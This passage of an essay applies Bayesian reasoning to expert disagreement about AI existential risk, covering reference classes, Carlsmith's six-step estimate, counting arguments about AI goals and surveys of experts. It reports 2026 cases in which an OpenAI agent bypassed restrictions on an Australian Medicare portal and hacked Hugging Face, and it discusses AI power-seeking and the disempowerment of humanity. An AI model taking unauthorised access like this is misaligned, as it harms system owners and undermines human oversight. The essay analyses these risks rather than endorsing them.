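This follows from Bayes' rule if every possible underlying frequency was equally likely before the first case. The two thirds in Aumann's coin example, after one head in one toss, came from the same reasoning.

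People who start low often point out that humanity has survived every new technology, including many that frightened people. If we count 831 technologies and no extinctions, the rule gives 1/833, or 0.12%, the same as the skeptical group's median in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. But most inventions could not have killed everyone however badly things went. Someone who counts only the technologies that might have, and thinks there have been three, gets 1/5, or 20%, which is the concerned group's median. I chose these counts to match the medians, and there is no sign that either group reasoned this way. Still, two people who use the same rule and agree that no technology has caused extinction can end up with the full 208-fold gap in odds between the groups, just because they disagree about which technologies are similar to AI.

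A common objection to using past technologies as a reference class is survivorship bias. If a technology had wiped us out, nobody would be here to count it, so anyone able to check the record will find it clean. The usual answer is that the same could be said of any danger, real or imagined, so it gives no reason for a high estimate either. This seems right, because the objection only removes a piece of evidence and leaves people with whatever they believed before they started counting. The objection also doesn't apply to smaller disasters, which would leave survivors to count them, and no single technology has killed a tenth of humanity.

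Failed predictions of doom are another popular class. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists the objection that the world usually doesn't change tremendously when people think it is about to, and that people are biased towards apocalyptic conclusions. If 50 predictions of human extinction have all failed, the rule gives 1/52, or about 2%. Survivorship bias applies here too, since nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. The class also includes both religious prophecies and technical arguments, and it measures how reliable the predictors are rather than how dangerous AI is. Anyone who judges by predictors can choose a class with a better record. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who puts the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%, cites the failed predictions in his favour but concedes that the people who said AI would be a big deal have a pretty good track record.

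Comparisons with a more capable species or civilisation give much higher starting probabilities. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare humanity facing a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to the Aztecs facing guns. Other people use the example of the human species that ours outlived. If there were five and all are gone, the rule gives 6/7, or 86%.

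Critics of this comparison object that the causes of those extinctions are disputed. They add that most animal species that have met humans still exist, so a reference class of all animals would give a far lower probability of extinction, although hardly any of those animals control their own future. Another objection is that Neanderthals didn't design *Homo sapiens* or test us before releasing us. Bentham's Bulldog adds that conquerors had armies and could run huge numbers of experiments, while John von Neumann, perhaps the smartest person who ever lived, could not have taken over the world. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replies in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that an ambitious AI could also acquire capital, labour and allies, and could copy itself almost instantly.

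The counts in this table are only illustrations:

| Reference class | Count | Starting probability | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All major technologies | 0 extinctions in 831 | 0.12% | Most could not have killed everyone |
| Technologies that might have killed everyone | 0 extinctions in 3 | 20% | Three cases say very little |
| Predictions of human extinction | 0 correct in 50 | 2% | It measures the predictors |
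| Other human species | 5 extinctions in 5 | 86% | They didn't build or train us |

A Bayesian can average the classes instead of choosing one, weighting each by how well she thinks it fits. The class with the highest probability then dominates the average even if she gives it little weight. If she gives 10% of the weight to the comparison with other human species and 90% to the comparison with all technologies, she starts at 8.7%. If she gives the species comparison only 1% of the weight, she starts at 1%. So two people who both find that comparison far-fetched can have starting probabilities that differ ninefold.

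### Who has the burden of proof?

Some people resist choosing a reference class and say that the other side has to prove its case, but Bayes' rule has no burden of proof. A person who says that AI is safe until someone shows otherwise has, in effect, a low prior for catastrophe, and a person who says that developers must first prove it safe may have a high one. Or they may have the same credence and disagree about what to do if the evidence is inconclusive, which the burden of proof settles much as it does in a court.

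Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want governments to restrict AI development, because they think a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that even a 1% chance that we will develop, within a decade, a technology we can't be confident of surviving justifies precautions and urgent research. Someone who puts that chance at 1% could accept either position.

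Asking for a "conservative" estimate doesn't help determine how likely something is, because what counts as conservative depends on which mistake a person would rather make. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2001 that a conservative revenue forecast for a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, while a conservative engineering forecast assumes ten times as much.

People also confuse "my prior is low" with "your evidence is weak". Harms complains that reviewers criticise the idea behind *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because the evidence for it isn't conclusive, which is no reason to think the idea false. In the discussion of his post, a defender of the book imagined someone who proposes a wild idea before the invention of telescopes and supports it with a convoluted argument. A listener who initially gives the idea a 1% chance stays at about 1% after hearing the argument. She disbelieves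 the idea because her prior was low, and the weakness of the argument only explains why she didn't change her mind. A listener who started at 50% would find the argument just as weak and stay at 50%.

Another participant objected that if the leading experts write a whole book and it contains nothing convincing, this counts against their claim. It does if convincing evidence would have been more likely were the claim true. Suppose a reader who puts the risk at 10% thinks the book had a 40% chance of convincing her if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it isn't. Its failure to convince her then has a likelihood ratio of 60/90, or two thirds, which lowers her estimate to about 7%. The book's defender accepted the principle but noted that MIRI expects consensus to be hard to reach before advanced AI arrives. If so, the lack of convincing evidence should hardly lower anyone's estimate, but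 it can't raise it either, so a pessimist who relies on this defence needs other grounds for a high estimate.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In the 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, breaks one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. The AI systems he considers outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, make plans to pursue objectives, and understand how they could gain or keep power. Carlsmith gives each step a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying the six gives the probability that all of them happen. Reviewers of the report then gave their own probabilities for these steps. They included Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the most worried, and the philosopher David Thorstad, the least worried. Soares gives his own off-the-cuff numbers in *Comments on Carlsmith's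 “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Soares | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 77% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 90% | 20% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% | 75% | 0.1% |
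| Some misaligned ones seek power in high-impact ways | 65% | 95% | 90% | 30% |
| This grows into the disempowerment of all humanity | 40% | 95% | 95% | 0.5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| **All six multiplied** | **5%** | **69%** | **44%** | **0.00002%** |

Carlsmith's answer was about 5%. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, notes that he raised it to over 10% a year later. Small changes in the inputs can double such an estimate. If each of his first five numbers rises by 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46% and 80% becomes 92%, the product goes from 5.1% to 10.3%.

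The highest product in the table is about three million times the lowest. Soares and Thorstad are fairly close on whether such systems will be feasible and almost agree that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. They differ most on how hard alignment is and whether misaligned systems could defeat everyone.

Soares thinks that the method itself distorts the answer. Most people want to look reasonably uncertain about each step, so they choose numbers near 50%, and the product of n steps ends up near 1 in 2ⁿ. Three steps at 50% give 12.5%, and six give 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% is between these, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the format. Six steps at 90% give 53%, so the answer depends heavily on whether people are willing to use numbers that sound overconfident. Yudkowsky calls this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. The standard example is the statistician Nate Silver's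 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination, which was far too low because Silver divided the path to the nomination into stages.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one is conditional on the earlier steps, but people don't revise the later numbers enough. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous, in which case each of the six steps has a 90% chance, or safe, in which case each has a 10% chance. On its own, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 1.6%. But if the first step happens, AI is probably dangerous, so the second step should get 82%, the third 89%, and the rest nearly 90%. The correct product is 27%, about seventeen times as high.

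Carlsmith replies that some events do require many separate things to go a certain way. His example, where multiplying the probabilities is clearly appropriate, is the prediction that on New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after winning the lottery. He agrees that hidden common causes matter and suggests a few, such as sudden progress in AI or general incompetence in society. But he doubts that the technical difficulty of alignment has much to do with when AI arrives or how well governments respond. He also considers three steps close to the minimum for this argument, since powerful AI must arrive, alignment must be a real problem, and people must fail to solve it.

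The bias can also run in the other direction. If survival requires six things to go right, and each has a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the probability of survival is 1.6% and that of catastrophe is 98%. Soares gives a milder example in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a pretty easy alignment problem (75%), and a competent research culture (60%). Multiplying these would give a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. He doesn't endorse these numbers. He wants people who break catastrophe into steps to do the same for survival and then reconcile the two estimates.

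Carlsmith answered that the estimate depends on whether survival requires all three conditions, and he thinks it clearly might not. If humanity still has a 30% chance of surviving when at least one is missing, its overall chance rises from 22.5% to 46%. Carlsmith's own estimate needs a similar correction, because an AI catastrophe could happen without one of his six steps. The forecaster Eli Lifland, another reviewer, put the probability of catastrophe by the six-step route at 30% and of any AI-caused existential catastrophe at 35–40%. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland argues that Carlsmith should ask how we could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how we might avoid it, since a world that has avoided catastrophe so far could still suffer one later.

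The number of steps probably explains little of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares. Carlsmith also wrote a three-step version, which gave about 5% as well, although he may have adjusted its numbers to fit. Soares got 77% with three steps and 69% with six, so the extra steps lowered his odds by a factor of 1.5. When both use three steps, Soares's odds are still more than 60 times Carlsmith's, because they disagree about alignment and about society's ability to correct its mistakes. People without strong views on the individual steps are more exposed to bias from the number of steps, since they have little besides the format to go on.

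### The argument over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Essentially the same dispute came up again when Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He lists five things that could prevent a catastrophe, each conditional on the earlier ones failing:

- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough (70%).
- Better alignment methods solve the problem (70%).
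- A frightening near-miss leads people to shut the systems down (60%).
- The systems turn out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

All five protections must fail for a catastrophe to happen, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. He considers this an insanely high risk. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but said he had avoided it by explicitly assuming at each stage that the earlier protections had failed. He also pointed out that people make the opposite mistake when they find a detailed story convincing without multiplying the probabilities of its parts.

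Harms replies that saying "conditional on" isn't enough. Bentham's Bulldog had defended his numbers partly by taking an outside view of each step, which means making a rough estimate that ignores the details. Harms does the same with a different list, in which humanity must survive superintelligence each year for a hundred years, starting in 2026. A 99% chance of survival sounds generous for any single year, but the chance of surviving all hundred is then only 37%, so AI would have a 63% chance of killing everyone. The length of the list isn't a good enough reason to accept that number.

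More specifically, Harms argues that the list counts the same protection twice. The second protection is training with human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model towards the answers they prefer. The third matters only if the second has failed, yet the reasons for optimism about it include steering the AI's drives with reinforcement learning, which is the same kind of training. Harms would combine the two into a single 91% chance that alignment works. The arithmetic stays the same, but 91% is harder to present as modest uncertainty. A commenter later pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog had meant the second protection to cover current alignment methods in general, and Harms accepted the correction. If anything, this broader meaning increases the overlap, because several of the methods listed for the third protection are also current ones.

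Harms also breaks the near-miss into five parts. The AI must do something scary, people must notice, they must band together, they must win, and they must then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each part has an 80% chance, the near-miss has a 33% chance instead of 60%, which would raise the overall risk from 2.6% to 4.4%. Harms is applying the method he criticises to the conditions for survival, so his 33% is open to the same objection. A society frightened enough to fight an AI and win would be much more likely than usual to ban it afterwards.

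Harms would prefer to use only two stages, whether anyone builds superintelligence and whether things go well if they do. He counts a ban after a near-miss as not building it, so such a ban supports the book's thesis instead of weakening it. Without the possibility of a shutdown, Bentham's Bulldog's own numbers imply a 7.2% risk from building superintelligence. Harms says that anyone who puts that risk below 5% is overconfident or uninformed, so on this reading Bentham's Bulldog is above his threshold. They still disagree about alignment, but part of the apparent gap arose because Bentham's Bulldog was estimating what will happen, while Harms was estimating what would happen if nobody halted development.

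### Counting the goals an AI might have

The largest gap in the table of Carlsmith's steps was over alignment, where Soares gave 90% and Thorstad 0.1%. One common reason for a high number is a counting argument. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes an AI trained to paint a barn red, which might end up wanting red barns, smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours. Proponents of the argument think that most goals compatible with good behaviour in training would be dangerous in a far more capable system, so they conclude that a system that behaves well probably has a dangerous goal. Harms describes developers as trying to find a small region in a space with a nearly infinite number of dimensions.

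Getting from "most goals" to "probably" requires assigning probabilities to the goals. The simplest way is the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. Its well-known defect is that the answer depends on how we describe the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. If every length is equally likely, the chance that the side is under 1 centimetre is one half. If instead every volume up to 8 cubic centimetres is equally likely, the chance of the same outcome, a volume under 1 cubic centimetre, is one eighth. The problem is worse with goals, because nobody knows how to list them.

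Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made this objection in 2024 and argued that the same sort of counting gives false predictions about neural networks. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs and now gets 1,000 new pictures. There are 2 to the power of 1,000 ways to label them. Only one is correct, and the great majority get about half of the pictures right. If every labelling that fits the training pictures were equally likely, the network would probably get about half of the new pictures right. But trained networks label most new pictures correctly, because training strongly favours some solutions over others. They concluded that counting goals provides no evidence of doom, which for a Bayesian means a likelihood ratio of 1.

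One way to repair the argument is to weight each goal by how easily training would find it, instead of weighting all goals equally. If training favours simple solutions, the weighted count correctly predicts that networks will recognise cats they weren't trained on. But the argument then depends on whether a dangerous goal is simpler, or easier for training to find, than "do what people meant". Nobody can measure this yet, so the repaired argument is easier to defend but gives much less reason to expect a dangerous goal.

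A second reply is that the new pictures in the cat example resemble the training pictures, whereas an AI that could seize power would be in a situation it had never encountered in training. More data of the same kind also doesn't fix errors in what people reward. Harms points out that if human raters prefer flattery to unwelcome truths, an AI that learns their preferences perfectly will learn to flatter. I think this reply shows that good performance on familiar cases doesn't guarantee good goals. But it doesn't show that most of the alternative goals are catastrophic, since an AI that flatters people may be a nuisance without wanting to seize power.

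Pessimists usually argue that a wrong goal would lead to catastrophe because power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to the mathematical results that people cite for this claim. Bentham's Bulldog objects that most people's aims in life don't imply that they should conquer the Earth. The argument also assumes that the AI has goals at all. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, begins her outline of the case for AI risk with this assumption, then lists the gaps she sees in that case. Someone who accepts the counting argument, the usefulness of power and the existence of goals can easily reach a 90% probability that alignment fails. Rejecting any of the three removes this reason for a high probability but doesn't by itself justify a low one.

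### Can anyone justify a number?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who wants to convince a skeptic has three options: past frequencies, a theory, or her own judgement and track record. They think none of these works well enough for governments to rely on the resulting probability.

"AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy" argues that past frequencies can't supply a starting probability because AI catastrophe has no suitable reference class. In its view, animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents don't help predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. It also argues that AI lacks the kind of theory that lets scientists estimate the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts too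 large for anyone to have seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin global agriculture. The closest attempts for AI estimate how much computing power it would need to match a human brain, which doesn't help predict whether it would escape control.

That leaves judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster has a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to a question as different as AI existential risk. They also argue that nobody can tell from a record whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly, their forecasts differ for only one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. Under the logarithmic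 score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, their average scores differ by around 0.0001, while luck moves each score by about 0.3. Showing which forecaster is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts, or a trillion under the more common Brier score, which uses squared errors.

This is a good argument against trusting anyone to tell 0.01% from 1%, but a much weaker one against estimates like the concerned group's 20%. Under the logarithmic score, the number of forecasts needed to detect a forecaster who never goes below some minimum probability grows roughly as 1 divided by the fourth power of that minimum, so about 600 forecasts would be enough to detect one who never goes below 20%. A forecaster's record can therefore reveal a general habit of exaggerating on that scale, but not a habit of exaggerating only about AI.

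Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to give higher estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons for underestimates too, but set them aside because they think the people who want restrictions have to justify their numbers. That rule is reasonable for policy debate, but someone who wants an accurate credence has to consider errors in both directions.

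The best reply, which a reader made in a comment under the essay, is that uncertainty weakens the claims of both sides. Without a reference class, a theory or a track record, an estimate of 0.12% is no better supported than one of 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of either claim.

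They could answer that they never offered a probability, and that a government can choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. That is sensible advice, but someone still has to decide which estimates belong in the range. They remark that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, which have no reference class either. When the head of a US agency called her own 15% estimate optimistic, they said it was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist. That puts their limit for an optimist at roughly 0.015%, and they don't say how they arrived at it.

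## How much comes from seeing different evidence and arguments?

Two people who start from the same probability can end up far apart if one has learned things the other hasn't. With AI risk, this can happen because a company keeps a fact private, because hardly anyone has read about a fact that is public, or because some people have never heard the main arguments. If such gaps explain the disagreement, it should shrink as people learn more, and people who have seen the same evidence and arguments should mostly agree.

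### Facts that companies haven't published

During an evaluation in June 2026, OpenAI had an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks largely on its own) research public spending on medicine. After failing to get some data elsewhere, the agent bypassed the restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved files that weren't public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls this possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

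The breach happened on 18 June. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August and told the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, from documents tabled in parliament, that OpenAI emailed a public mailbox and that the prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach for another nine days. The public found out on 24 September, when some people at OpenAI had known for about six weeks.

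Suppose Ann works on OpenAI's security team, Ben works elsewhere, and both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% in early August. Both also think a security breach at OpenAI was twice as likely to have happened by now if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. When Ann hears of the breach, her odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, or about 18%, while Ben stays at 10%. They disagree for six weeks, though neither has made a mistake, until Ben reads about the breach in the news and moves to 18% too.

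The doubling is probably too high. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI found the Australian breaches while reviewing its training incidents, after the revelation that its agents had hacked the US technology company Hugging Face. So Ben had already heard about one serious breach before Ann knew anything secret, and a second of the same kind adds less evidence. Even a full doubling would be only one of the nearly eight doublings that separate the skeptical and concerned groups of 2023.

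Ben's 10% should also include a guess at what the companies are holding back. If he expects the hidden news to be bad on balance, he should raise his estimate before he hears it. He has some grounds for such a guess. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI publicly discussed what it called the "wiki incident" only after a Reuters story, and said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour. Anthropic links to a redacted version of its August 2026 risk report, so outsiders can read only part of the company's assessment.

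Unpublished evidence can also be reassuring. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had looked for unauthorised access to the country's government systems and found none, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. People outside the company have to rely on his statement because they can't see the evidence behind it.

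People who work at an AI company also don't necessarily know more. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach either until almost eight weeks after it happened. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, agreed at the same inquiry that Australia might not have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

### Do people inside the companies agree?

If secrets like this one caused the disagreement, people at AI companies would mostly agree with each other and differ from everyone else. Some of their public statements do express similar concerns. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote after Coxon's resignation that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and also said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).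 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (Axios, 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

Senior staff usually see more of the secret evidence, so Marks's remark is what we would expect if that evidence is alarming. But he was speaking for himself and gave no figures. People who were already worried may also have joined early and risen to senior positions, in which case they were worried before they had access to the evidence.

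Several other people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta or DeepMind told the BBC they doubted the warnings of mass death, according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an Albanian account of the BBC's report. Some replied to the warnings with "Lol". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there found the new fear exaggerated because it came with so little detail and evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. We can't infer from these interviews how common such views are, because neither the interviewees nor the employees who post warnings are a representative sample.

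Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understand the risks well. Yet models at both companies have taken unauthorised actions in the real world, so employees at both have seen some alarming evidence of the same general kind. If Coxon is right, the difference may come more from whom each company hires than from what employees see at work.

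A July 2026 petition for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development gives some idea of how many employees of AI companies are worried. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves a copy of the list of signatories from 28 July, which has 1,134 employees of AI companies, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. But a signature doesn't show how likely the signer thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may sign because the precaution seems to have little downside, while someone who puts it at 50% may refuse because she thinks a slowdown would let a worse company take the lead. Even a stated 10% may not tell us much more, since *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) suggests that inside a lab it may be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

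The most extreme estimates don't correlate with access to unpublished facts either. Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy, at the top of the range, don't work at AI companies, and LeCun, near the bottom, was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. Unpublished facts can explain why an employee and an outsider disagree for a few weeks, but they're a poor explanation for a disagreement that also exists among employees.

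### Published facts that few people read

The documents on the Medicare breach run to almost 100 pages, and few people will read them. Someone who has seen only a headline about an AI hacking Medicare may imagine stolen patient files. In its email to the agency, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of the model reading patient-level records, deleting data or keeping its access. If she reads this and believes it, her estimate of the risk should fall a little. Someone who missed the story would probably raise his estimate after reading the documents, so reading them would bring the two estimates closer together.

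This sort of ignorance is easy to correct, so it should matter least among people who study the subject for a living. They seldom dispute the facts about current systems, but they still disagree. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, describes security experts who argue that the incidents on record call for tighter oversight, not panic. These experts already know about the incidents that frighten other people, so hearing about them again is unlikely to change their minds.

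A language model is a crude substitute for someone who has read nearly everything about AI existential risk, because its training data include a large share of the public text on the subject. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. When the models reasoned for longer, their estimates barely changed, though their uncertainty widened, mostly toward higher risk. The 10% in the title is also the median that AI researchers gave in the December 2024 survey. But the training data also include people's published estimates, and developers train the models further on how to answer, so their answers may repeat a popular number rather than reflect the evidence.

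### Can arguments count as evidence?

An ideal Bayesian learns nothing from arguments, because she has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what she knows. Coherence requires her to give every logical truth a credence of 100%. Real people fall short of this, so someone may be unsure whether 8,051 is prime until a friend points out that it is 83 times 97. He is right to change his mind, even though he has learned nothing new about the world outside arithmetic. Two people can therefore have the same facts and the same prior but disagree because only one has heard an argument that would have changed both their credences.

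In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for this effect among AI experts. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics. The few safety researchers came mostly from a fellowship in Cambridge that also supported the study. People who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to respond.

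Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". One was instrumental convergence, the claim that some subgoals, such as self-preservation and power, are useful for almost any goal. At least 37% of the experts had heard of it, not 21% as stated in the paper's abstract. According to the results section, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% must have known it a little, because a table groups the other 63% as having never heard of it or *only* heard of it. Some of that 63% had probably heard of it too, which would put the total above 37%.

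Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, and Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in the first, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool", think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is generally overstated. They also tend to want advanced AI sooner. People in the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

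The clusters come from correlations between answers, which show that certain beliefs tend to go together, but not that the experts split into two camps with few people in between. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, the average answer was 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to neutral. Academics averaged 3.3, people in industry 3.6 and safety researchers 1.6. The last figure deserves little weight, because all nine averages for safety researchers match whole numbers divided by seven, after rounding, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

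People who knew the safety ideas better were somewhat more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% (the correlation squared) of the variation in this sample's answers.

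Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. This may be true, but a correlation can't show whether reading the arguments made people concerned or concern led them to read the arguments. Working in AI safety could also make people both more familiar with the arguments and more concerned. A skeptic could use the same survey to argue that some people might be worried because they don't understand how the systems work, since the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

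To test whether reading arguments affects concern, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents then rated the nine statements again. Their concern rose slightly, but the data weren't strong enough to show that the readings had made any difference.

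This doesn't mean that arguments never persuade experts, because only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, which is enough to detect a large effect but not a modest one. The texts, which took less than five minutes to read, contained nothing new for people who had known the ideas for years and may have been too short to explain them to the others.

### What one talk did to its audience

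A longer presentation had a clearer effect. In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

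About 180 people attended, and 89 of them could be matched across the two surveys. Their mean estimate of the risk, assuming that AI development continues largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed where they were. The people who had heard least about the subject moved most:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change, in percentage points |
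|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

We would expect this pattern if arguments move people the first time they hear them but not after that. None of the experts raised their estimate, perhaps because they had already taken everything Soares said into account. But there were only ten experts, so the 20% who lowered their estimates were two people.

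In the Harvard survey, though, familiarity with the arguments wasn't significantly correlated with people's estimates before the talk. This doesn't fit so well with the idea that hearing the arguments makes people worried, since those who had heard more should then have arrived with higher estimates. In Field's survey, familiarity was associated with concern. One possible reason is that everyone at the Harvard talk had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, so even the newcomers may have been unusually worried already.

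The event's only speaker was arguing for his own book and is also an author of the study. Listeners may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. No comparison group heard a different talk. The second survey took place the same evening, so nobody knows how many people kept their new estimates.

The study's likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 compares the best-fitting explanation of the 29 upward and 6 downward moves with the assumption that both directions were equally likely. It is strong evidence that people in the audience moved up, but it doesn't show whether they were right to. The rise in the mean multiplies the odds by about 1.3, and it would take about 21 such increases to cover the 208-fold gap between the concerned and skeptical groups. Even the newcomers' 12-point rise is small compared with that gap. People who already know the arguments can't expect to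 move even that far when they hear them again, and the disagreement in the 2023 adversarial collaboration persisted through weeks of shared study.

### How many arguments did people try first?

The Harvard audience could tell from the book's title which conclusion Soares would defend. A listener who expected the talk to be persuasive whether or not AI is dangerous had little reason to change her estimate of the risk when it was. The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised the same problem about the whole case for AI risk in a 2023 essay, *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. He wrote that a small, intelligent community has put a lot of work into producing convincing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community has put the same effort into finding counterarguments.

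Suppose that a search for a convincing argument succeeds 30% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false, because clever people can sometimes make a false claim sound convincing. Each success then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and each failure has a ratio of 0.7/0.9, or 7/9. If people searched 5 times and found three convincing arguments, the combined ratio is

3³ × (7/9)² ≈ 16

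which favours the claim 16 to 1. If they searched 30 times and found the same three arguments, it is

3³ × (7/9)²⁷ ≈ 1/33

which counts against the claim 33 to 1. Thirty searches would produce about three convincing arguments on average if the claim were false, and about nine if it were true.

A reader who starts at 10% should go to 64% in the first case and to 0.3% in the second. She has read the same three arguments in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from failed searches she was never told about. With 16 searches, the three successes and thirteen failures would almost exactly cancel. The success rates are invented, but the example shows that hidden failures could in principle shift an estimate by as much as the whole gap between the concerned and skeptical groups.

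The main reply is that a reader can check an argument instead of counting how many others failed. A valid proof remains valid even if its author made 27 mistakes before finding it. The number of failures matters when the reader can't fully judge the argument and has to rely on how convincing it sounds. Most arguments about AI risk fall between these two cases. She can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but whether training is likely to produce dangerous goals is largely a matter of judgement, so a persuasive presentation can mislead her there.

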